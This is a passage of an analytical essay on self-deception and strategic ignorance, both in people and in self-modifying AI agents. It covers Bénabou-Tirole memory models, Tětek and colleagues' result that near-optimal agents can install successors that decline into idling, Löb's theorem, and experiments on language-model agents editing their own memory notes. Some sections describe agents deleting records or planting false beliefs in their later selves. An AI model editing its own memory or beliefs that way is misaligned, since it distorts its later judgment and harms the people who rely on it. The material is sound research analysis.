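If she doesn't know the harm, she expects a harm of 6.7. Half of that is more than 3, so she abstains and gets 0. If she learns the harm, her expected payoff is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1 = -0.2$, so in the morning she prefers not to find out. If her preferences stayed the same all day, she would abstain when the harm was 4, and the information would be worth 0.2. Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers expected utility, depends on the later self choosing what the earlier self would have chosen with the same evidence.

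The same person would want the information if she started out less worried. If she expected a harm of 5, she would smoke unless she learned something alarming, so the information could only discourage her from smoking. Bénabou and Tirole prove a similar result about self-confidence. A person who is too discouraged to make an effort welcomes news about her ability, since it can only encourage her. But if someone avoids such news to protect her motivation, anyone with greater initial confidence would avoid it too, because they have more to lose.

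Some people reduce their chances of success to avoid learning about themselves. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which people with fragile self-confidence, before taking an intelligence test, chose to take drugs that impaired their performance. They would then learn little from a bad result. People might also want such an excuse to give to others, but Bénabou and Tirole's model deals only with what people conceal from themselves.

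### Forgetting bad news

Often a person has already received the news and can decide only whether to remember it. Bénabou and Tirole model this as a game between a person's present and later selves. The present self learns something about her ability and can influence whether her later self will remember it. She can do this by dwelling on praise, avoiding people who remind her of a failure, or looking for reasons to dismiss a critic, even if she cannot delete a memory directly.

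If bad news never arrives, her later self will have no memory of any. But a blank memory might also mean that she has forgotten some. Let $q$ be the probability that there was no bad news, and let $\lambda$ be the probability that she remembers bad news when there is some. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a blank memory is accurate is

$$r = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-\lambda)}.$$

$r$ is 1 if she always remembers bad news and falls to $q$ if she always forgets it, in which case the blank memory adds nothing to what she knew at the start.

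An example based on one in the paper's appendix shows the consequences. Tomorrow a woman will decide whether to attempt a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds. The effort will cost her 12 or 48, with equal probability, and she will know which before she decides. With probability 0.3, she gets no bad news today and is certain to succeed if she tries. If she does get bad news, her chance of success is 0.2. When she decides, she will count the later prize at half its value.

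If she remembers bad news, the project will seem to be worth only $0.5 \times 20 = 10$, so she won't try even when the effort costs 12. From today's point of view that is a mistake, because the attempt would have brought her 8 on average. She would like to hide the news, but the result depends on how much her later self trusts a blank memory:

- **If her later self trusts it completely,** the project will seem to be worth 50, and she will try at either cost. Trying gains her 8 when the cost is 12 and loses her 28 when it is 48, for an average loss of 10. She therefore prefers to remember the bad news.
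- **If her later self knows that she always forgets bad news,** she will put her chance of success at 0.44, and the project will seem to be worth 22. She will try only when the cost is 12, so hiding the news gains her 4 on average.

Each habit sustains itself. If she usually remembers bad news, her later self will take the lack of any such memory as a sign that there was none. Hiding bad news would then make her overconfident, which gives her a reason to keep remembering. If she usually forgets bad news, her later self will distrust the lack of such memories. That distrust protects her from overconfidence, so forgetting remains attractive.

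| | Value after bad news | Value after no bad news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always remembers bad news | 0 | 70 | 21 |
| She always forgets it | 4 | 44 | 16 |
| She can bind herself to follow today's best plan | 4 | 70 | 23.8 |

Forgetting does more harm than good here because she can't fully trust her memory even when there really was no bad news. In that case she should attempt the project even at a cost of 48, but her doubt stops her. Yet once she has the habit, forgetting is still the better choice each time bad news arrives. Bénabou and Tirole describe people in this position as caught in a trap of their own making, which a friend or therapist might help them escape by reminding them of the facts.

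Denial can also be the better habit. If the effort costs 12 with probability 0.9, always forgetting is worth 28.8 and always remembering about 25.3. Bénabou and Tirole find that self-deception tends to leave people better off on average when they rarely face costs high enough to discourage someone who doubts her own good record.

Charles Darwin noticed that he forgot facts and thoughts that contradicted his results more easily than favourable ones. For many years he therefore followed a rule of writing down every contradictory fact at once. The rule committed him to making unfavourable evidence harder to forget before he knew what that evidence would be.

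### How far self-deception can go

Forgetting can't raise a person's average confidence if her later self knows about the habit. If the woman always forgets bad news, she always puts her chance of success at 0.44. In 70 per cent of cases her true chance is 0.2, so she overestimates it by 0.24. In the other 30 per cent it is 1, so she underestimates it by 0.56. These errors cancel on average, because $0.7 \times 0.24 = 0.3 \times 0.56$. She is too optimistic most of the time, but her later belief is on average equal to her present one, as with ordinary learning.

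This means many people can be wrong in the same direction. In a large population of people like her, 70 per cent would overestimate themselves without anyone breaking Bayes' rule. Bénabou and Tirole offer this as a partial explanation of why most people seem to think too well of themselves. They accept that real people may not fully allow for their own selective memory. In an earlier version of the model, they relaxed the assumption that people do, and the main results still held as long as people allowed for it enough.

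An agent that could edit its memory precisely might avoid the limit by also erasing its knowledge of the habit. It could then give its later self any belief. After bad news, it would do best to make its later self believe that the probability of success is 0.4, double the true 0.2. The later self would halve the value of the prize and so see the project as worth 20, as the present self does. It would try at a cost of 12 and refuse at 48. In the model, the ideal false belief is always the true probability divided by $\beta$, so that the exaggeration cancels the impatience.

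The same agent would not need false beliefs if it could bind its later self to a rule. The last row of the table shows the best result any rule can achieve. This case satisfies the earlier inequality $V^g \le V^*$, by which no edit can do better than the best policy, whereas the robbery violates it. But the agent can't be assumed to follow the best policy if it doesn't edit itself. The woman needs to deceive herself only because she can't trust herself to act on the truth.

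Sometimes the useful distortion is unflattering. A student who needs only to pass an exam may relax if she thinks she is good at the subject, so she has a reason to play down her earlier grades. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people sometimes hide their successes, rather than their failures, from themselves.

### Whose present goals count

The man with the safe wants the same things throughout the robbery, so it is clear which goals should decide whether he erases the combination. The smoker's goals, however, depend on the time of day. In the morning, she would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid learning how harmful smoking is. By her evening goals, the same information would be worth 0.65, because she could smoke with a clear conscience if the harm was 1 or 4. Each self chooses only what its own present goals favour.

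Ignorance can therefore help either self, depending on which one controls the information. *Strategic self-ignorance* describes an experiment in which people chose whether to see free information about the calories in a meal. Fifty-eight per cent chose not to, and those at risk ate significantly more calories. The proposed explanation is that ignorance lets people enjoy themselves now without feeling guilty about the effect on their future selves. Unlike the smoker, who stays ignorant to restrain an impatient self, the impatient self here avoids information that could restrain it.

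One way to settle such conflicts is to judge every choice by its effect on the person's whole life. Parfit (1984) describes an imaginary man, Proximus, who cares more about his nearer future just because it is nearer. According to the self-interest theory, on which each person should do what is best for himself, Proximus is irrational when he knowingly does what will be worse for him. Under this theory, he may discount what is uncertain but not what is merely remote. By this standard, the smoker's morning self is right, but earlier selves have no general authority over later ones, since an earlier self could be the one who wants to indulge.

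Sometimes an agent's successive selves have no conflict to settle. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that in their model every outcome with strategic ignorance is better for all of them than the outcome in which she learns everything. This is possible because each self also wants to restrain later selves. Even the evening smoker would like to be patient from tomorrow onwards, since tomorrow's pleasure and the harm that follows are both still in the future. If she could edit her own preferences, she might smoke tonight and remove her impatience before morning.

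These questions don't arise in Theorem 16, which uses the agent's initial utility function to evaluate everything, or in Hibbard's result, which assumes a constant discount factor. Without a fixed standard like these, the claim that an agent makes only alterations its present goals favour is much weaker. It still applies to each edit when the agent makes it, but a series of such edits may serve none of the agent's goals well. The woman who always forgets bad news, for example, ends up with 16 instead of 21.

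Even an agent with a fixed standard protects only what it cares about. If the safe contained a neighbour's medicine and the owner gave no weight to the neighbour's health, erasing the combination would still be worth 0.74 to him, though nobody could then reach the medicine in time. A surgeon who forgets her failures may stay confident in routine operations, but her patients bear much of the risk when she attempts one she should have declined. The islander with the bomb serves his own goals by making himself carry out his threats, but he enslaves someone else in doing so.

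Deliberate ignorance can harm strangers too. USC's *Too Much Information?* (2008), a news release about research by the economists Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo, describes how someone can influence public opinion by choosing when to stop learning, even if everyone sees the same evidence. For example, a drug company that has to publish every study of a new drug may decide to stop running trials if early ones find no short-term side effects. It has withheld no results, but the people who take the drug bear the risk of any harm that longer trials would have found.

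## Agents that choose imperfectly

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always picks the best action. No real agent can do this in a complicated world, and one that nearly does so may not be nearly safe. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent whose choices are only slightly worse than the best can modify itself, step by step, into one that achieves nothing.

### Four imperfections

Tětek and colleagues keep the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which each action names the policy for the next step. They then consider four ways in which an agent can fall short:

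- It chooses an action whose value is up to $\epsilon$ below the best.
- Its utility function differs from the correct one by up to $\epsilon$ at each step.
- Its world model misjudges the probability of any set of percepts by up to $\epsilon$.
- Its discount factor is lower than the correct one, so it is too impatient.

They call an agent that chooses imperfectly an $\epsilon$-optimiser. After a history $h$, its policy $\pi$ satisfies

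$$Q\bigl(h\,\pi(h)\bigr) \ge \sup_{\pi'} Q\bigl(h\,\pi'(h)\bigr) - \epsilon,$$

where the term with $\sup$ is the highest value that any policy's choice could have. These values take account of how each successor will behave. An agent with a wrong goal, world model or discount factor still chooses perfectly, but by a mistaken standard.

For each imperfection, Tětek and colleagues ask how much value the agent could lose from step $t$ onwards, compared with the best it could still achieve. They do not discount this loss for the steps that have already passed.

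### How a small loss grows

An $\epsilon$-optimiser that can modify itself may lose, on average over the possible percepts, as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

In the proof, a loss of $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the first step. The agent's first choice and everything that follows from it lose at most $\epsilon$ in total, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The other term in the formula is the most any agent could earn.

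The proof includes an example that comes close to this bound. An agent earns 1 at each step if it works and 0 if it idles. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, so that it can earn at most 10, and let $\epsilon = 0.1$. Each policy determines whether the agent works at the current step and which policy it follows next. The agent works under the first 44 policies and idles under all later ones. Measured from the first step, this plan loses only $10 \times 0.9^{44}$, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance $\epsilon$.

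| Step | Most the agent could lose | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 21 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 31 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| 41 | 6.77 | 6.56 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 |

Each policy replaces itself with one that is a step closer to idling, which increases the loss by a factor of $1/0.9$, or about 11 per cent. The second policy already loses 0.108, which is more than the tolerance, but nothing requires it to stay within the tolerance that applied to the first.

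The decline in the example happens only because the first policy hands control to other policies. Tětek and colleagues describe an $\epsilon$-optimiser as coming within $\epsilon$ of the best in any situation it might get into. The first policy passes this test because, whenever it is in charge, it works and begins a new run of 44 working steps, whatever has happened before. A fixed policy could also work for 44 steps and then idle, but it would fail the test at the second step.

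Choosing more carefully delays the decline only a little. If the tolerance falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the agent in the example can start idling at step 67 instead of step 45. A higher discount factor delays it more. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance that is again 1 per cent of the maximum, idling cannot start until step 460.

The bound limits only the average loss, so the agent can lose everything much sooner after one unlucky percept. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and a warning light has a 1 per cent chance of coming on at the first step. The agent could install a policy that idles forever if it sees the light. The expected loss is $0.01 \times 9 = 0.09$, which is within the tolerance, but if the light comes on, the agent gains nothing from the second step onwards. Tětek and colleagues give a similar example, though their wording has the agent behave badly after the common percept.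 This appears to be a slip, because the expected loss would then be far too large.

Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives Theorem 16, which seems to hold as Everitt and colleagues stated it. Tětek and colleagues claim that it then holds only with probability 1, which would allow exceptions after sequences of percepts with zero probability. But every percept in their model has a probability above zero, so no finite sequence has zero probability.

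Measured from the first step, the idling agent gives up less than 1 per cent of what it could have earned. But the decline matters to people who will still depend on the agent at step 45. Tětek and colleagues think this is usually the case, because designers may discount the future to make planning manageable rather than because they care less about it.

Their result describes the worst case and does not predict that every imperfect agent will decline. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that know how large their errors are. That knowledge might not help, because an agent would use the same imperfect judgment to reason about its errors.

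### Errors that stay the same size

The other three imperfections do not grow in this way. Suppose an agent misjudges the value of every policy by at most $\delta$ and chooses the policy that looks best. At worst, it overrates its chosen policy by $\delta$ and underrates the best policy by $\delta$, so it loses at most $2\delta$.

If an agent's utility function is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at each step, its estimate of a policy's total value is off by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For example, an agent might score two jobs at 0.95 per step when one is really worth 1 and the other 0.9. It may then take the worse job forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it would lose 1 out of 10, which is the maximum loss for an error of 0.05.

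Errors in random directions do not cancel out, because the agent picks whatever it happens to overrate. In an example by Tětek and colleagues, each score is too high or too low at random, and an error of 0.05 still produces an expected loss of 0.25.

As with false beliefs, self-modification makes none of this worse, because the agent's mistaken standard never changes and each later policy does as well by that standard as the first. But an imperfect chooser can install a successor that is worse even by the chooser's own standard.

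But a loss that stays the same size can still be enormous. As the earlier bound for false beliefs showed, an error of 0.1 in the world model can lose an agent 9.5 out of 10. Impatience can be nearly as bad. Suppose that the correct discount factor is 0.99, so that an agent could earn up to 100, but the agent uses 0.9. It has to choose between two projects:

| | Pays | Value to the agent | Correct value |
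|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 1 a step for seven steps, then nothing | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Slow project | Nothing for seven steps, then 1 a step forever | 4.8 | 93.2 |

The agent takes the quick project and loses 86.4, close to the largest loss possible with these two discount factors, which is about 87.2. The agent's present and later selves all discount at the same constant rate, so they don't disagree as the smoker's morning and evening selves do, and they will all protect the same bad plan.

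An agent can have all four imperfections at once. Tětek and colleagues bound its loss by adding the bounds for each imperfection, and only the bound for imperfect choice grows with time. They note that a designer can sometimes improve the overall guarantee by changing the agent's discount factor. A more impatient agent depends less on its model of the distant future, where errors have had longer to build up, but it gives up more long-term value and its performance can decline faster.

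### Small mistakes in editing memory and belief

The agents that Tětek and colleagues study can have false beliefs but cannot edit them, and every policy these agents install receives the true history. Agents that could edit their memories or beliefs would face the same danger, because such an edit amounts to a change of policy. This conclusion extends their result and is not one of their theorems.

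Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.1 has a record that will save it 0.7 on a trip 20 steps from now. Today the record is worth $0.7 \times 0.9^{20}$, or about 0.085, which is below the tolerance, so the agent may delete it. If it does, it loses the full 0.7 when the trip comes, and it may have no way to recover the information.

A belief edit can do harm in the same way. At the river, raising the belief in the bridge from 0.6 to 0.99 lowers the value of the trip by 0.1, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 may make the edit. An agent with a tolerance of only 0.01 can end up with the same belief if it looks just one edit ahead:

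1. It raises its belief from 0.6 to 0.69. It would still take the detour, so it expects to lose nothing.
2. It raises its belief from 0.69 to 0.72. It will now cross, which its present belief values at 0.69, so it expects to lose 0.01.
3. It raises its belief from 0.72 to 0.99. It was going to cross anyway, so it expects to lose nothing.

According to its original belief, the agent has lost 0.1, which is ten times its tolerance. If it had foreseen all three edits, it would have refused to start. Belief edits carry this extra risk because each one changes the standard the agent uses to judge the next. In the model of Tětek and colleagues, that standard stays fixed.

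### Agents that act only on proof

An agent might try to avoid small mistakes by making only changes it can prove harmless. The Gödel machine has a rule of this kind. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explain why such an agent can have trouble approving even an obviously safe change.

The trouble comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let $\Box S$ mean that the statement $S$ is provable from $T$. Then

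$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box S \to S), \text{ then } T \vdash S,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". In words, if one can prove from the axioms that $S$ is true whenever it is provable, then one can already prove $S$. It follows that nobody can use the axioms to show that they are reliable about statements they leave open.

Suppose an agent crosses a bridge only when it has proved from its axioms that the bridge is safe. It is considering handing over to a successor that follows the same rule, uses the same axioms and will come to bridges the agent has never seen. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove, for each of those bridges, that if the axioms prove the bridge safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for bridges it can already prove safe. So it cannot in general approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

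An agent may be able to approve a successor with weaker axioms, since a strong set of axioms can sometimes be used to prove a weaker set reliable. But that successor would need a successor with still weaker axioms, and each generation could prove less than the last. Simply allowing the agent to trust its successors can instead lead it to put off an important task forever. If it has to press a button at some point, it can reason that its successor will press it, and every successor can reason the same way.

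An agent that can change its mathematical beliefs might want to add to its axioms the claim that they never lead to a falsehood. Few mathematicians would object if the axioms were those of ordinary arithmetic, but the agent could not prove from its existing axioms that the addition was harmless. Theorem 16 avoids this difficulty because it assumes that the agent knows the exact value of every policy and never needs a proof. An agent that accepted strong evidence in place of proof could approve its successor, but it would sometimes be wrong and might then suffer the growing losses that Tětek and colleagues describe.

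### Notes that agents write for themselves

Agents built on language models already edit something like their own memories. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that a language model keeps no state of its own. It turns a prompt into a response, and an agent is a program that runs the model in a loop and stores what happens. For the agent to remember anything between sessions, the program has to save it, often as text, and include it in a later prompt.

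*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents two memory files. One is a log of events, which the agent may only add to. The other contains facts and techniques that the agent thinks it has learned, and the agent may rewrite it at any time. When a session starts, the program shows the model the whole second file and a one-line summary of each event in the log. The agent can open the log to read the full entries.

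The log is a memory in the sense used so far, but the second file is also part of the agent's world model. An agent that deletes a line about how high it can jump changes what it expects to happen as well as what it remembers. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same.

Cloos and colleagues put 13 of these agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island. The island has platforms of various heights, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent 30 hours there without a task. Every hour the program reset the island and started a new session, so only the agent's files carried over. The agents climbed, built towers, laid out patterns and invented games.

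Afterwards, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent four tasks, with an hour per task, and compared the results with those of 13 agents whose files were blank.

| Task | Agents with notes | Agents with blank files |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
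| Throw a block onto the highest point from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | About the same, and every agent passed 4 blocks |

The notes were the only difference between the two groups, so they must account for the better results. The two agents with very short towers were a sign that notes could also do harm.

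### Erasing what an agent believes

To find out, Cloos and colleagues chose three of the experienced agents and erased every mention of one idea from each agent's files. They then ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each task.

Agent 7 had plenty of blocks but built poor towers. Its notes contained the false belief that stacking blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. After this belief was erased, the agent built significantly taller towers.

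Agent 2 had learned that throwing the rock hard produces extra blocks. Without this knowledge, it built an average of two five-block towers, the most that the original twelve blocks allow, instead of six. Its results on the other tasks did not change.

Agent 1 had discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in the middle of a jump. Cloos and colleagues had not known that their simulator allowed this. After they erased the technique, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the highest point, compared with 60 seconds before. But it did better at putting as many objects there as possible, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

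An ideal agent would never improve by losing a true piece of information, because it could always ignore that information. Agent 1 did improve, so it had not been making the best use of what it knew. The results cover only three agents, which Cloos and colleagues picked because of what was in the agents' notes. Repeating each test five times shows that an effect did not come from a single unusual run, but it does not show how often notes help or harm agents in general.

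A false note can also keep an agent from discovering the error, just as the river agent never learns about the bridge if it always takes the detour. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping lifted it only about two centimetres and was useless for climbing, and added advice not to waste time trying. It never set foot on a raised platform in 30 hours or in the later tests, though other agents repeatedly jumped onto platforms.

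Other agents did correct their notes. Agent 10 recorded that it had mastered juggling two blocks. When it tried for 50 rounds, its program reported success in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. It worked out that it had been catching the blocks just after letting go of them. It added a correction to its log, rewrote the technique in its other file and then completed ten genuine rounds in 30.7 seconds. The agent changed its beliefs because of evidence, so this was learning rather than belief modification.

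### Storing probabilities instead of conclusions

Part of Agent 12's mistake was recording a doubtful conclusion as fact. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that most memory systems for language-model agents encourage this. Their example is an agent that gets no reply from an online service and records that the service has failed. The agent then avoids the service, so it never discovers that the fault was temporary.

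Their system keeps several possible conclusions about the same thing, each with a number between 0 and 1. A new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports a conclusion with strength $\Delta$, its number rises from $p$ to

$$\min\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\bigr).$$

For example, an observation of strength 0.5 raises a conclusion's number from 0.8 to 0.9. If an observation supports a rival conclusion, the number falls to 0.25, however high it was. When the agent looks something up, it sees the competing conclusions and their numbers.

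Liao and colleagues call these numbers probabilities, but explain that they are confidence scores, which need not add up to 1. The language model estimates how strong each observation is. The result can depend on the order in which evidence arrives. If a conclusion starts at 0.8, support of strength 0.5 followed by contrary evidence lowers it to 0.25, but the same evidence in the opposite order lowers it to 0.625. If the two observations were independent, Bayes' rule would give the same answer in either order.

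They tested the system on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. In the comparison setting, the agent succeeded in 59.9 per cent of tasks. When they kept all the conclusions but hid the probabilities, it succeeded in 51.8 per cent, and when they kept only the most likely conclusion, in 28.7 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing the alternatives. But ReadAgent, an existing system that stores no probabilities, reached 54.0 per cent, so the drop to 28.7 per cent may reflect their system more than a general weakness of single conclusions.

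The ALFWorld test also leaves out the vicious circle that the system is meant to break, because Liao and colleagues built the memory beforehand from expert demonstrations and the agent's own mistakes did not add to its notes during the test. In a separate experiment, they planted 102 false conclusions in the memory and then supplied both good and misleading observations. Their system corrected nearly twice as many of the false conclusions as one that kept a single conclusion for each item.

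Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a different system, which updates probabilities using Bayes' rule. On questions about three long conversations, replacing this update with a rule that kept only the latest value did not reduce accuracy, because people in ordinary conversations seldom supply unreliable evidence that contradicts what they said before. On a benchmark that Singh designed around contradictory and outdated facts, with information about how reliable each source was, the Bayesian system scored 100 and the simpler rule 67. An agent gains little from storing probabilities unless it also knows how far to trust its evidence.

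Singh's system also becomes less certain of a belief that it has not updated for some time. If $p$ is the old probability of one of $n$ possible values, then after a time $s$ it becomes

$$\lambda^{s} p + (1-\lambda^{s})\,\frac{1}{n},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and controls how fast the old belief fades. Suppose that the river agent was 95 per cent sure that the bridge was sound ten months ago, and that $\lambda$ is 0.9 a month. It is now only about 66 per cent sure, so it takes the detour. This is a sensible response if bridges often collapse and people often repair them. If the state of the bridge never changes, the agent is throwing away good evidence.

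### Agents that decide what to delete

These rules for storing and fading beliefs are fixed, so the agent does not choose what to forget. The agents on the island could delete lines from their files of facts and techniques, and they were instructed to rewrite beliefs that turned out to be false. Cloos and colleagues found that the agents rarely deleted anything, and the files grew steadily.

Other systems learn from rewards in training when to add, change or delete a memory entry. Liao and colleagues list four: Memory-R1, MEM1, Agentic Memory and MemRL. The agent that Zhu and colleagues trained to clear its own transcript makes a similar choice. This training strengthens habits that led to good results on the training tasks, so an agent could learn a useful habit of deleting entries without being able to predict how any particular deletion would change its later choices.

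These systems do not test Theorem 16 or its extension to memory and belief, because the argument is about an agent that maximises expected utility and foresees the effects of its edits, and nobody has shown that a language-model agent does either. On the island, the experimenters did the erasing, and for the first 30 hours the agents had no assigned goal by which to judge a change to their notes. The agents also did not know which tasks they would face later.

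An experiment closer to the theorem would give an agent a clear goal and ask it to predict how it would act after each of several edits to its notes. The experimenters could then let it choose whether to make the edits whose effects it had predicted accurately. If it accepted an edit that it expected to harm its goal, it would not be the kind of agent the theorem describes.
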